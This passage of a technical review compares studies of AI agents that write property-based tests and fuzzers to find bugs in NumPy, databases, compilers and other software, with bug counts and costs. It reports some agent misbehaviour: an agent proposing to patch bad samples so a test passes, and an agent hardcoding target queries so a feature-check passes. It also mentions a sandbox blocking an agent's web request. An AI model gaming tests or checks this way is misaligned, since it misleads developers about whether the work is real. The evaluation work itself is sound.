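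The agent found negative samples but not the error in the calculation that produced them, and its report suggested replacing them with zero. In another run a month later, according to Maaz and colleagues' transcript, it found samples of exactly zero and suggested replacing them with the smallest positive number. Either change would have made the test pass, or nearly pass, but left the other samples inaccurate. Maaz and colleagues traced the error themselves and rewrote the calculation. NumPy's maintainers showed that the new calculation's relative error was nearly ten orders of magnitude lower, and they included it in version 2.3.4.

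The bug in AWS Lambda Powertools, a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, is much simpler. The function should split a dictionary into chunks of a given size:

```python
def slice_dictionary(data, chunk_size):
    for _ in range(0, len(data), chunk_size):
        yield {key: data[key] for key in itertools.islice(data, chunk_size)}
```

On each pass through the loop, `islice` starts again at the beginning of the dictionary, so every chunk contains the same items. Hypothesis shrank the failing input to a dictionary with two entries and a chunk size of one. The agent's suggested fix creates a single iterator before the loop, so each chunk starts where the previous one ended.

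`item_hash` hashes each element of a list and then calls `.sort()` on the result. That method sorts the list in place and returns `None`, so the function hashes `None` whatever the list contained. The agent suggested using `sorted()` instead, which returns the sorted list.

The bug was real, but the agent found it by testing a false property. The test requires any two different lists to have different hashes. But the function sorts the hashes so that order doesn't matter, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] should have the same hash. The test could therefore still fail after the agent's own fix, and a developer who added it to the project could get false alarms.

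The tokenizers bug was a typo in a tool that shows how a language model's input is split into pieces. The typo left the closing parenthesis off HSL colors, a standard format on web pages, producing values such as `hsl(10,32%,64%`. The agent checked the output against a pattern for valid HSL colors and rated the bug medium severity. ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers* lists the fix among the library's published changes.

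A single example test with a sensible expected answer would have caught any of these last three bugs. The color code was wrong for every label, `item_hash` was wrong for every list, and `slice_dictionary` was wrong for every dictionary that didn't fit into one chunk. All three came from the randomly drawn packages, while the one bug that depended on unusual inputs came from NumPy, which far more people have tested. In less-tested code, the agent's value may come more from checking functions that nobody had checked carefully than from generating many inputs.

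### Properties the authors never intended

The fifth report was the false alarm about dateutil's `easter` function, which calculates the date of Easter by one of three methods. According to dateutil's *easter* documentation, method 1 is the original calculation in the Julian calendar, method 2 converts that date to the Gregorian calendar, and method 3 is the revised Gregorian calculation that Western churches use.

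For the year 2480, method 1 gives April 19 in the Julian calendar and method 2 gives May 5 in the Gregorian calendar. These are the same day, a Sunday, because the calendars will be 16 days apart. But Python read April 19 as a Gregorian date, which is a Friday.

The report also listed May 5 as an error, on the grounds that Easter can't fall after April 25. That limit holds for Western Easter but not for Orthodox Easter, which fell on May 5 in 2024. The agent's suggested patch would have made `easter` raise an error whenever the result wasn't a Sunday in March or April, so it would have rejected many correct dates.

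Maaz and colleagues made this mistake too when they selected the report as one of their five. The Hypothesis developers' later explanation is also slightly wrong. They write that the function always returns the date in the Gregorian calendar, but if method 1 did that, its result would be a Sunday.

The same developers call misunderstanding a property "by far the most fundamental failure mode" of their test-writing command. Maaz and colleagues don't break down the 22 invalid reports in their sample by cause, so it isn't clear how many came from misunderstood properties.

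Another example comes from requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. It stores HTTP status codes in an object of class `LookupDict`, which inherits from Python's dictionary type. The agent concluded from the name and the inheritance that the object should behave like a dictionary, and found that it doesn't. A user had already complained about this on GitHub in 2022. After the user stored the value 700 under the key `my_code`, the object listed `my_code` among its keys, but looking up the key returned nothing because the class overrides the lookup to read from a different place.

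Most people would consider that a bug. The user quoted an earlier comment from the project saying that the class "absolutely includes all of the dict methods", but a maintainer replied that the object was never meant to work like a dictionary. Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about a report like this one, which helps explain the low kappa.

The rule that the agent may test only properties claimed in the code doesn't help much with `LookupDict`, since inheriting from the dictionary type looks like a claim to behave like a dictionary. The two mistakes also call for different remedies. The documentation for `easter` contained the information the agent needed, so a model that reads more carefully should get it right. A maintainer had explained the intention behind `LookupDict` in a reply to an old complaint. The agent had internet access and could have found the reply, but the prompt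 doesn't include an instruction to search for earlier issues before filing a report.

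## Does the method find bugs in databases, compilers and system software?

Agents have found bugs in databases, compilers and system software, including programs that people have tested heavily for decades. Naziri and colleagues ran Agentic-PBT on PostgreSQL, GCC, OpenSSH and seven other programs, and by October 2026 maintainers had confirmed 65 new bugs, with at least one in each program. Two other projects, which used agents differently, found dozens more bugs in SQLite, PostgreSQL and DuckDB.

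However, the totals are easy to misread because studies define a confirmed bug differently. One study counts a bug as confirmed once a maintainer has accepted it, while another may count bugs that nobody outside the project has seen.

### From 742 features to 180 reports

Naziri and colleagues' bug hunt covered 742 features of the ten programs, which they call focal points. The researchers picked them from the documentation, the test files and the pull requests that had fixed earlier bugs. Each session with Claude Opus 5 covered one feature, and the search had four steps:

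1. The agent wrote and revised tests for up to 20 minutes. For the engines that serve language models, which are slow to start, it had up to an hour.
2. The finished tests ran for an hour per feature on one processor core, without a model.
3. A second agent discarded the failures it considered false and merged the rest into distinct candidate bugs.
4. A researcher read a candidate, reproduced it on the program's newest version and reported it with a short script that triggers it.

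The agent couldn't look up known bugs during a session. Its copy of the source code had no Git history, and its container could connect only to the model. It tried once to fetch a web page, and the container blocked the request.

The researchers reported 180 bugs. Maintainers have confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet decided on 68. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, after the model's knowledge cutoff but before the agent found them. The other 65 are new, and maintainers have fixed 23 of them. The tests may have found more than 180 bugs, because the researchers hadn't read every candidate.

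Here "confirmed" means that a maintainer accepted the bug as real, whether or not it was fixed. One test compared ArangoDB's `SUBSTITUTE` function, which replaces text within a string, with Python's replacement function. The test failed on an empty string, for which ArangoDB returned null and a warning. ArangoDB's developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day. Another test crashed Clang by combining an unusual calling convention with a `long double` parameter. A developer labelled that report confirmed, but Clang's developers have not fixed any of the new bugs from this study.

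### Why the rates don't rank the domains

The results differ a lot between domains:

| Domain | Features | Reports | New | Duplicate | Rejected | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 180 | 50 | 30 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Engines serving language models | 153 | 66 | 8 | 36 | 1 | 21 |
| Databases | 240 | 32 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| System software | 77 | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Compilers | 92 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
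| Total | 742 | 180 | 65 | 44 | 3 | 68 |

The databases had 0.02 new confirmed bugs per feature and the system software had 0.18. Much of the gap comes from how quickly maintainers reply, so it doesn't mean that databases have fewer bugs or that agents are worse at testing them. PostgreSQL's developers have decided on one of nine reports and ArangoDB's on five of 23, but Cronie's maintainers confirmed all 13 reports they received, although they have fixed only one of the bugs. Those 13 are nearly all of the new bugs in system software, with just one from OpenSSH.

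The order of the domains also depends on what one counts:

| Domain | New confirmed bugs per feature | With duplicates | If every pending report is a new bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning libraries | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Engines serving language models | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Databases | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| System software | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Compilers | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The engines that serve language models rank second-lowest when duplicates are excluded and highest when they are included. The agent found plenty of real bugs in these engines, but other people had usually reported them first. The second column is a better measure of how well the agent detects bugs, though a maintainer who wants to learn something new would care about the first.

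Naziri and colleagues warn against ranking the domains, because they chose the features from different sources and tested versions of different ages. For example, they ran the bug hunt on OpenSSH 8.9, although version 10.5 was available. They reported only bugs that still occurred in the newest version, so some of that search probably went into bugs that OpenSSH's developers had already fixed. Features also differ in size and can range from a single configuration keyword to a whole Python class.

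### From raw failures to confirmed bugs

Most of the failures a developer first sees when running such tests are false alarms. The best estimate of the proportion comes from the comparison with Proptest-AI, in which Agentic-PBT's tests of 300 features produced 627 distinct failures. Two researchers reviewed 30 of these and judged nine (30%) to be real. The agent had already revised any test whose failure it recognized as a false alarm.

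The reviewers agreed with each other much more often than those in the trial on Python packages (kappa 0.69, compared with 0.31). They had decided in advance to count a failure as real if it violated documented behavior, exposed a security defect, or showed the program behaving differently from another implementation where both specify the same behavior. Most of the programs also have detailed manuals, which probably made failures easier to judge.

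Maintainers, by contrast, rejected only three of the 112 reports they decided on, or 2.7%. The sorting between the two stages must therefore have been very selective. Suppose that a share r of the raw failures are real, and that the sorting keeps a share k of the real ones and a share f of the false ones. The odds that a report is real are then

r / (1 − r) × k / f

If r is 30%, the odds that a failure is real are 0.43 before sorting and 109 to 3, or about 36, afterwards. A real failure was therefore about 85 times as likely as a false one to survive the sorting (k/f ≈ 85). Duplicates may inflate this ratio, because maintainers can confirm a bug more easily if someone else has already reported it. Without duplicates, the odds after sorting are 65 to 3 and the ratio is about 50. At that ratio, the sorting must have removed at least 98% of the false failures, even if it kept every real one.

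This is a rough estimate. The 30% comes from a small sample (95% confidence interval 17% to 48%), mostly from different sessions than the reports. It counts failures, while the rejection rate counts bugs, and one bug can make many tests fail. Maintainers could also reject the pending reports more often than the decided ones. If they rejected a quarter of the pending reports, the overall rejection rate would rise to 11%.

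The low rejection rate therefore reflects the whole process, including the researchers' reading, and doesn't show that the agent's output is reliable by itself. Naziri and colleagues don't report how many failures the second agent discarded or how many candidates the researchers turned down, so it isn't clear whether the agent could have done the sorting alone. They also don't say how many hours they spent reading.

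No one reviewed the failures that the second agent discarded, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many real bugs it threw away.

The bug hunt's model cost is also missing, but the comparison gives some idea of it. The comparison's 300 sessions cost $671 and led to 30 of the 180 reports, or about $22 per report. Bug-hunt sessions could run longer, so each may have cost more.

### Is the agent better than plain prompting?

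Proptest-AI, which asks a model for tests without running them, provides a baseline for how much the agent adds. The table gives their results with Opus 5:

| | Agentic-PBT | Proptest-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 2,352 | 6,853 |
| Model cost | $671 | $646 |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real failures in a sample of 30 | 9 (30%) | 4 (13%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 17% to 48% | 5% to 30% |
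| Estimated real failures in total | 190 (104 to 300) | 170 (69 to 385) |

The confidence intervals overlap, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the tools were equally accurate, samples of this size would differ by five or more real failures about 20% of the time. Reviewing roughly 90 failures from each tool would have given an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

The last row is more surprising, because the two tools may have found about the same number of real failures for the same money. If the sampled rates are right, the agent's advantage is that it produces fewer false ones. A developer would read about two false failures for each real one with Agentic-PBT, and six or seven with Proptest-AI. That difference matters because people have to spend time reading failures, while the tools can write more tests with little human effort.

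The agent covered more branches on seven of the ten programs, but its large leads were all on the four that tests call directly from Python, where it reached 33% to 136% more. On the six databases, compilers and system programs, neither tool led by more than 9%.

Some of these small gaps may be luck. The researchers repeated the fuzzing three times, and on PostgreSQL the two tools' ranges overlapped. Each tool wrote its tests only once with each model, and test writing can vary more than fuzzing, as it did with FuzzAgent.

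The agent led more consistently when both methods used a weaker model. Naziri and colleagues repeated the comparison with GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper open-weight model, and Agentic-PBT covered more code than Proptest-AI on all ten programs. On GCC, switching models cut Proptest-AI's coverage from 296,000 branches to 169,000, but Agentic-PBT's only from 282,000 to 251,000. Running the tests may help a weaker model notice mistakes that a stronger one wouldn't make.

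The 300 agent sessions cost $13 with GLM-5.3-Flash, about a fiftieth of the cost with Opus 5. But the researchers didn't review the failures from those tests, so the savings per real bug are unknown.

### Ephyra's 349 bugs

Keles reports a larger total with Ephyra: 349 bugs in 14 systems, of which 300 have gone to the projects' developers. Most of the remaining 49 were already known to those developers, not worth reporting in Keles's view or still waiting to be filed. The 349 bugs come from four efforts that involved very different amounts of human work:

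| Effort | Systems | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive sessions, in which a person directed the agent | 6 | 167 |
| Automatic campaign of about eight hours | 5 | 80 |
| Later automatic runs on the same five systems | 5 | 72 |
| Trial on compilers | 3 | 30 |

The interactive sessions found 72 bugs in Turso (a newer database designed to be compatible with SQLite), 63 in SQLite itself and 16 in PostgreSQL. The other 16 were in the web address parser ada-url, the policy engine Cedar, and QED, a program that proves SQL queries equivalent. Keles doesn't report the model cost or the human hours for these sessions.

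Six of the 63 SQLite bugs came from code review rather than a fuzzing run. These six count as results of the sessions, but not as evidence that generated tests find bugs.

The costs are available for the automatic campaign:

| System | Source of the right answer | Bugs | Agent cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uutils coreutils | GNU coreutils | 30 | $87 | $2.90 |
| brush | bash | 17 | $67 | $3.94 |
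| gitoxide | git | 14 | $45 | $3.21 |
| DuckDB | Relations between queries | 11 | $74 | $6.73 |
| DataFusion | Relations between queries | 8 | $57 | $7.13 |
| Total | | 80 | $330 | $4.13 |

The first three systems are Rust versions of old command-line tools, and finding a bug in them cost about half as much as finding one in the two query engines. Two likely reasons are that the original tools give the expected result for any input, while relations between queries reveal only some errors, and that the rewrites are younger than the tools they imitate and still differ from them in small ways. One of the bugs, which the maintainers fixed, was in `od`, a command that displays a file's contents. In one mode, it printed positions in the file with seven digits where GNU's version prints six.

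### What do "confirmed" and "verified" mean?

Keles calls the 167 interactive bugs "confirmed" and the 80 campaign bugs "verified" but defines neither word. Both presumably mean that the bugs passed triage within Keles's project. "Confirmed" can't mean that the software's developers agreed that all 167 were bugs, because Keles hasn't yet reported three of them and decided not to report two, and ada-url's developers closed one report without planning a fix.

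The list of bugs in the appendix has no status for a bug that developers have accepted but not fixed. The status "reported" covers both those bugs and reports that nobody has answered. The number of fixes is therefore the only available measure of outside agreement, and it is a minimum:

| System | Bugs | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 63 | 44, and 2 more partly |
| Turso | 72 | 36 |
| PostgreSQL | 16 | 0 |
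| ada-url | 12 | 5 |
| Cedar and QED | 4 | 1 |
| Interactive total | 167 | 86 |
| Automatic campaign | 80 | About 17 |

Developers have fixed about half of the bugs found interactively, compared with about a fifth of those from the automatic campaign. The projects differ too much to tell whether a person's guidance led to better bugs. Developers on some projects may also not have reached the reports yet. An existing issue or pull request already covered five of the eight DataFusion bugs, so those could hardly have counted as new successes.

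The contrast between SQLite and PostgreSQL probably reflects differences between the projects more than differences between the bugs. SQLite's developers have adapted to AI-generated bug reports. Willison (2026), in *sqlite AGENTS.md*, writes that the project received so many, of varying quality, that it opened a separate forum for them. The developers refuse code written by agents but accept agents' bug reports that include a test case reproducing the problem. Richard Hipp, the lead developer, was fixing the reported bugs in quick succession.

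By July, the results had led to fixes in a SQLite release. The notes for version 3.53.4 list fixes for problems in the preceding versions "mostly coming from AIs" (SQLite, 2026), which presumably means that AIs reported most of the problems. A correct report to SQLite thus has a good chance of a quick fix.

PostgreSQL's developers have fixed none of Keles's 16 bugs and had decided on only one of Naziri and colleagues' nine reports. This isn't evidence that the reports are wrong, because clearly false alarms would probably have led to at least a few rejections, and neither study records any from PostgreSQL.

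### Adding features to an existing database tester

Agents can also improve a tool that already finds bugs. In *Agentic Evolution of SQL Test Generators*, Zhong and Rigger (2026) did this with SQLancer++, which generates random SQL queries. In their system, Gungnir, agents look for SQL features that SQLancer++ can't yet produce and add them to its generator. The generator then runs without a model.

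The agents don't write the oracle. Gungnir relies on an established metamorphic one called ternary logic partitioning. In SQL a condition p can be true, false or NULL for each row, so the rows returned by a query Q must satisfy

rows(Q) = rows(Q where p) + rows(Q where not p) + rows(Q where p is NULL)

The plus signs mean that the test combines the three results and keeps duplicate rows. One SQLite query returned no rows, but adding a condition to it produced three. A condition can only remove rows, so one of the two results had to be wrong, and the test could report a bug without determining which. With this oracle, a model's misunderstanding of SQL is less likely to cause a false alarm, but a query with more than one correct result can still cause one.

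The agent may claim to have added a feature that the generator can't produce. Gungnir therefore requires the agent to supply a record of the choices that lead the generator to a target query. A program replays those choices and checks that the generator produces exactly that query. In a test with 50 features, the agent worked on them one at a time in separate conversations. The finished generator could reproduce 47 of the target queries with this check and 37 without it.

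The check can be gamed, like Ephyra's metrics. When the agent had to add all 50 features in one conversation, it wrote the 50 target queries directly into the generator. This passed every check, but the random queries barely varied in how they used the new features.

In the bug hunt, Zhong and Rigger submitted 45 reports, and developers confirmed 44 of them as bugs and have fixed 34:

| Database | Confirmed | Fixed |
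|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 18 | 18 |
| DuckDB | 22 | 14 |
| PostgreSQL | 4 | 2 |

For 41 of the 44 bugs, the test case needed at least one SQL feature that the agents had added. This bug hunt found three wrong query results in PostgreSQL, where an earlier tool with the same oracle had found none. The added features probably explain much of the success, but not all of it, because an agent found some of the bugs by reading a database's source code.

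The researchers searched without a fixed plan or budget, so the effort behind the 45 reports is unclear. It is clearer for a separate run on DuckDB, which began with a single prompt telling the agents not to stop until they had found 20 unknown bugs. They stopped well short of that, after about 24 hours and 29 million SQL statements. Of the nine kinds of bugs the run found, an agent recognized four as already known and wrote reports on the other five, all of which DuckDB's developers confirmed.

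Running the model, DeepSeek Flash, cost $20.85, or $4.17 per confirmed bug. That is close to the $4.13 in Ephyra's campaign, but this result is stronger because the database's own developers judged the bugs. Five bugs in one database are too few to show what a typical run would cost.

### Yields compared

The share of reported bugs that were real can't be used to rank the tools, because each study counts something different. The share tends to be higher the more the results were screened before counting. It ranged from 30% for raw failures to over 90% for reports that researchers had reviewed before sending and maintainers had ruled on.

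The table gives the denominator and the judges for each result. Costs cover the model only.

| Study | What it counted | Result | Who judged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maaz and colleagues | 50 agent reports, sampled from the top-scoring 80% of 984 | 28 valid, 16 of them worth reporting | Two of the researchers | $9.93 per valid bug |
| Naziri and colleagues, raw failures | 30 of 627 distinct failures | 9 real | Two of the researchers | About $3.60 per real failure |
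| Naziri and colleagues, reports | 180 reports from 742 features | 109 confirmed (65 new), 3 rejected, 68 pending | Maintainers | About $22 per report in the tool comparison |
| Keles, interactive sessions | 167 bugs in 6 systems | 86 fixed | The project's own triage; maintainers for the fixes | Not given |
| Keles, automatic campaign | 80 bugs in 5 systems | About 17 fixed | The project's own triage; maintainers for the fixes | $4.13 per bug |
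| Zhong and Rigger | 45 reports on 3 databases | 44 confirmed, 34 of them fixed | Maintainers | $4.17 per confirmed bug in the DuckDB run |
| Lyu and colleagues (FuzzAgent) | 128 crashes left after automatic checks | 102 real | The researchers; maintainers acknowledged or fixed 90 | $3.17 per library |
| Sheng and colleagues (QuartetFuzz) | 42 reports from new harnesses | 29 confirmed or fixed, 2 rejected, 11 pending | Maintainers | Not given |

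## Which kinds of defects do agent-written tests find, and which do they miss?

Agent-written property-based tests mostly find wrong results, where the program runs normally but gives an incorrect answer. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported, 156 (87%) were wrong results, and the other 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The tests are worse at finding bugs that need a very unusual input, don't show in the program's output or appear only in a particular environment.

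### Two wrong results

The `SUBSTITUTE` bug in ArangoDB is a simple wrong result. The call `SUBSTITUTE("", "#", "replacement")` returned null when it should have returned an empty string, since there is nothing to replace. The agent's test generates strings of lowercase letters, including empty ones, so finding the input took little searching. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed the bug because the server kept running.

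The cronie bug took more work to detect. A cron schedule has five fields (minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week), and an asterisk matches every value. The manual also allows steps, so `*/2` in the last field means every second day, starting with Sunday. Cronie's `cronnext` program lists the times when a job will run. The agent's test generates a schedule and a window of up to five days, then compares that list with the times its own 92-line model predicts.

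The test failed on the schedule `* * * * */2`, with a window that starts on Sunday, 9 September 2001, at 01:46:40 UTC and ends 80,000 seconds later, exactly at midnight. The job should run every minute for the rest of Sunday, 1,333 times, but `cronnext` also listed 00:00 on Monday. Any shorter window would have missed the error, and a person reading the list could easily overlook one extra line.

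According to the bug report, `cronnext` ignores a day field that contains a step. The cause may be an old shortcut. According to crontab guru, a website about cron schedules, the original Vixie cron checks only whether a field's first character is an asterisk, and cronie's parser inherited this. The shortcut was harmless in 1988, but in 1993 Vixie cron added steps such as `*/2`, which also starts with an asterisk. The explanation is about cron in general, not `cronnext`, so the connection is a guess.

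### What the tests check

The tests find wrong results because nearly all of them check results. Naziri and colleagues had a model classify the main oracle in 500 of the agent's 2,622 tests:

| Oracle | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Contract | 54% |
| Metamorphic | 21.3% |
| Differential | 19.3% |
| Round trip | 3.5% |
| Does not crash | 1.5% |

Metamorphic and differential tests, which compare a run with another run or another implementation, make up 41% of the total. Their share is 51% for databases and deep learning libraries, but only 22% for the engines that serve language models. Tests of the deep learning libraries often compare a result with NumPy's. Tests of system software often use equivalences documented in the manual.

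Comparing outputs is useful when no single answer is correct, as with a language model's response. For example, the agent tested whether an engine gives the same response when it streams the text as when it returns it all at once. It also tested whether an engine applies the fine-tuned weights it accepts, by checking that they change the response. A vLLM bug report describes the engine accepting such weights but silently answering with the unmodified model.

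About 78% of the tests check a property stated in documentation, so they mainly test whether the program behaves as documented. Both bugs above violated documented behavior. Undocumented behavior gets less testing. The language model engines are an exception, with 56% of properties stated in documentation and 38% in code.

The tests also check the boundary between valid and invalid inputs poorly. Only 6% of them mainly check that the program rejects an invalid input. Some tests, like those for `nth_value` and Clang's address rounding, skip any input that the program rejects, so they miss cases where it wrongly rejects a valid one.

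Naziri and colleagues don't break down the 180 bugs by oracle, so it isn't clear which family finds the most bugs per test.

### Comparison with specialized fuzzers

Databases, compilers and deep learning libraries have specialized fuzzers. Naziri and colleagues compared five of these with Agentic-PBT's tests, running each fuzzer for 12 hours on 20 processor cores. MetaMut and GrayC mutate C programs to crash compilers, and a language model wrote MetaMut's mutation rules. SQLancer generates database queries, and FlashFuzz and Centaur test PyTorch.

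| Program | Agentic-PBT's branch coverage | Agentic-PBT's crashes | Fuzzers' crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC and Clang | 73% to 79% of MetaMut's | 4 | MetaMut 23, GrayC 4 |
| PostgreSQL | 85% of SQLancer's | 0 | SQLancer 0 |
| PyTorch | 1.1 times FlashFuzz's, 1.4 times Centaur's | 1 | FlashFuzz 1, Centaur 0 |

The coverage figures for the compilers and PostgreSQL favor the fuzzers because they count branches in the whole program. The fuzzers were free to exercise all of it, while the agent wrote tests for only 30 features of each program. That is 3% of the documented features the researchers listed for GCC, 5% for PostgreSQL and 6% for Clang. On PyTorch, all three tools tested the same 50 functions and classes, and the agent's tests did best. Three of the researchers helped develop both PyTorch fuzzers, so bias against those fuzzers is unlikely.

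Tests of 3% of GCC's features reach at least 73% of the leading tool's coverage, probably because compiling any program runs much of the same code. Whole-program coverage is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly either tool tested a given feature.

MetaMut was clearly better at crashing compilers. None of the agent's four compiler crashes matched one found by MetaMut or GrayC, which suggests that the methods complement each other. But four crashes are too few to be sure. Even if the fuzzers could find half of the crashes that agent-written tests find, there would be about a 6% chance that they would miss all four.

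The agent's tests weren't written to find crashes. For example, Clang crashed while compiling a test that defines the same C function with and without the `vectorcall` attribute and checks that both versions return the same value. The comparison also leaves out wrong results, which the agent is best at finding, because each tool checks for different ones. So it can't show which tool finds more bugs overall.

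### Joining fuzzers to written properties

Naziri and colleagues propose combining the two methods, though they haven't built a tool that does so. A fuzzer would generate the inputs and check properties that a language model extracts from the documentation. They also suggest steering the fuzzer toward the feature each property describes.

The steering would matter because most documented properties apply only to inputs of a certain form. For example, the `nth_value` test needs a query that calls two particular functions over the same window frame, and few random queries do that. A fuzzer looking for compiler crashes can mutate code freely, because a compiler shouldn't crash on any program. But to check a compiled program's output, the fuzzer would have to avoid undefined behavior, which random mutations can easily introduce.

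Some evidence suggests that it helps to separate writing library calls from writing assertions. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LISA, a tool for C and C++ libraries. One model writes sequences of library calls, with feedback that favors new combinations. A stronger model then divides each sequence into chunks and adds assertions about what should be true after each chunk.

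On seven libraries, LISA's tests had higher average branch coverage than the OSS-Fuzz harnesses. They also found nine more bugs than CityWalk, an earlier tool that uses a language model to write unit tests. The bugs were old ones that the researchers had put back into the code, and all of them produced wrong results without crashing. LISA's tests run fixed sequences of calls instead of generating many inputs, so these results don't show how well a fuzzer would work with properties written by a model.

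### Bugs that random inputs rarely reach

Some bugs appear only on inputs that a random generator almost never produces. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, looked for such bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their tool, AFuzz, gives an agent the report of an old bug. The agent works out the cause, looks for other code that might have the same flaw, and writes and runs programs to test each idea. AFuzz relies on the agent's reasoning instead of large numbers of random inputs.

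One of the bugs shows why this can help. A compiler inside V8 stored the number of inputs to an operation in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. One way to create many inputs is a branch table, a list of places the program can jump to. A single table may have at most 65,520 entries, just under the limit. The agent put a table of 33,000 entries in each half of an if-else statement, with all entries leading to the same place. That made 66,000 inputs, but the compiler stored the number as 464. The mismatch could make later code read or write outside the memory it should use.

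A generator that draws small tables would never trigger this. Coverage feedback would probably not help much either, since V8 runs mostly the same code for a table with ten entries as for one with 33,000. An agent could write a generator that draws sizes near the limit, but it would first have to notice the 16-bit field in the source code. The old bug report helped because it described a similar overflow in another of V8's compilers.

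AFuzz worked through about 750 old bugs in roughly a month and found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates. Developers had fixed 28 of the 40 when Park and Yun wrote. The bugs include memory errors, failed internal checks and many wrong results. For instance, on two types of processor, V8 rounded a number by adding 0.5 and then rounding down. For the largest number below 0.5, the sum rounds up to 1, so V8 returned 1 instead of 0. AFuzz found the same flawed method in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Apple's Safari browser.

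Fuzzilli, a leading JavaScript fuzzer, found no bugs in V8 in 72 hours. The comparison is unfair to Fuzzilli because Google already runs it on V8 and has presumably fixed most of the bugs it finds easily. V8's own fuzzers had found one of AFuzz's three duplicates a day before Park and Yun reported it.

AFuzz found nine bugs in three runs that cost about $1,000 each, or $330 per bug. Three similar runs without the old bug reports and the step that analyzes them found only two bugs, or $1,550 per bug. These counts are small, but they suggest that telling the agent what kind of flaw to look for helps a lot.

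### Behavior that the program doesn't show

A test can also miss a bug that doesn't show in the program's output. Naziri and colleagues call this low observability and consider it one of the main limits on such tests. It mostly affects tests of whole programs, which check only what the program prints.

Their example is the cronie test that uses the limit of 1,000 settings to tell whether cronie read a line as a setting or a job. The test is fragile because it would mistake a setting for a job if a later version allowed 1,001 settings. Many internal decisions may have no such side effect for a test to use.

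Naziri and colleagues suggest two remedies but tried neither. A user could tell the agent how to observe the behavior, or someone could add probes that report the program's internal decisions. The assertions that Antithesis's skills place inside the system under test work similarly, but they require source code access and a special build.

### Are these the bugs that maintainers fix?

Finding many real bugs doesn't mean finding the ones that matter most to a project. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, compared agents' findings with the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They then identified 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The agents audited the old code without internet access or the project's history. Two measures describe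 the results:

recall = reference bugs found / 2,457

precision = findings that match a reference bug / all findings

GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the best recall, finding 512 of the reference bugs (20.8%). It reported 8,285 findings and cost $1,185. No model had a precision above 8.1%. Stronger models and higher effort found more of the reference bugs mainly by reporting more findings, with little change in precision.

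These agents mostly read code. Their instructions were to spend their time reading and reasoning "rather than building test cases", although they could run short scripts to check an idea. The 20.8% therefore does not measure how well agent-written tests work.

### Why low precision doesn't mean false reports

A finding counts against precision if maintainers didn't fix the bug within 18 months, even if it is real. A panel of models checked 900 findings from nine of the audits and tried to demonstrate each bug by running code. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 84% of the findings that matched no reference bug. The share of all findings that it confirmed ranged from 64% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

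The panel was probably somewhat lenient. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and confirmed 103, while the panel confirmed 147. Of the 44 that only the panel confirmed, the researcher rejected nine and was unsure about 35. The researcher never confirmed a finding the panel had rejected. Most findings still appear to be real, but the share may be closer to 75%, the researcher's confirmation rate when unsure cases are excluded.

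Even a perfect tool would have low precision by this measure, because maintainers keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months. Paina and colleagues fitted curves to the rate of fixes and estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,195 and 9,389 of the bugs within five to ten years. A tool that reported exactly those bugs would have a precision between

2,457 / 9,389 = 26% and 2,457 / 5,195 = 47%

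The agents' 5% to 8% is well below even the lower figure, so the short time window explains only part of the gap. The agents must also be finding different bugs from the ones maintainers fix. Those bugs may still be important, since maintainers can't fix a bug they don't know about.

### Which bugs agents over-report

Paina and colleagues sorted all the bugs into 33 types. The table shows some of the largest differences:

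| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled edge value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Faulty regular expression | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Missing code for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 4.5% | 1.1% |

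Agents over-report faults visible in a few lines of code, while maintainers more often fix missing cases. An agent reading a function can see a wrong comparison, but it has to know what the function should support to notice a missing case. Users run into missing cases when they try something that ought to work, which may be why maintainers fix so many of them.

Agents tend to find the same bugs, so using several helps less than one might expect. In one comparison, another model found a reference bug 87% of the time when all nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found it, and 5% of the time when none did.

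### Would tests do better than reading?

Paina and colleagues also ran Agentic-PBT, which does write tests, on the ten Python projects. They used GPT-5.6 Luna for both methods:

| Method | Findings | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-PBT, medium effort | 97 | 0.9% | 15.5% | $4 |
| Agentic-PBT, high effort | 180 | 0.9% | 8.9% | $9 |
| Reading code, medium effort | 1,412 | 6.1% | 6.7% | $7 |

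At medium effort, a larger share of Agentic-PBT's findings matched bugs that maintainers fixed, but it found only about 14 of the 1,544 reference bugs in these projects. Reading code found about 94 for less than twice the cost. At high effort, Agentic-PBT reported 83 more findings, but only about one matched a reference bug.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much code each method examined. The code-reading agents covered the ten projects in 311 sessions, each on a small group of files. When Paina and colleagues asked one agent to audit a whole project in a single session, it also found less than 1% of the reference bugs. Running Agentic-PBT on the same small groups of files would be a fairer comparison.

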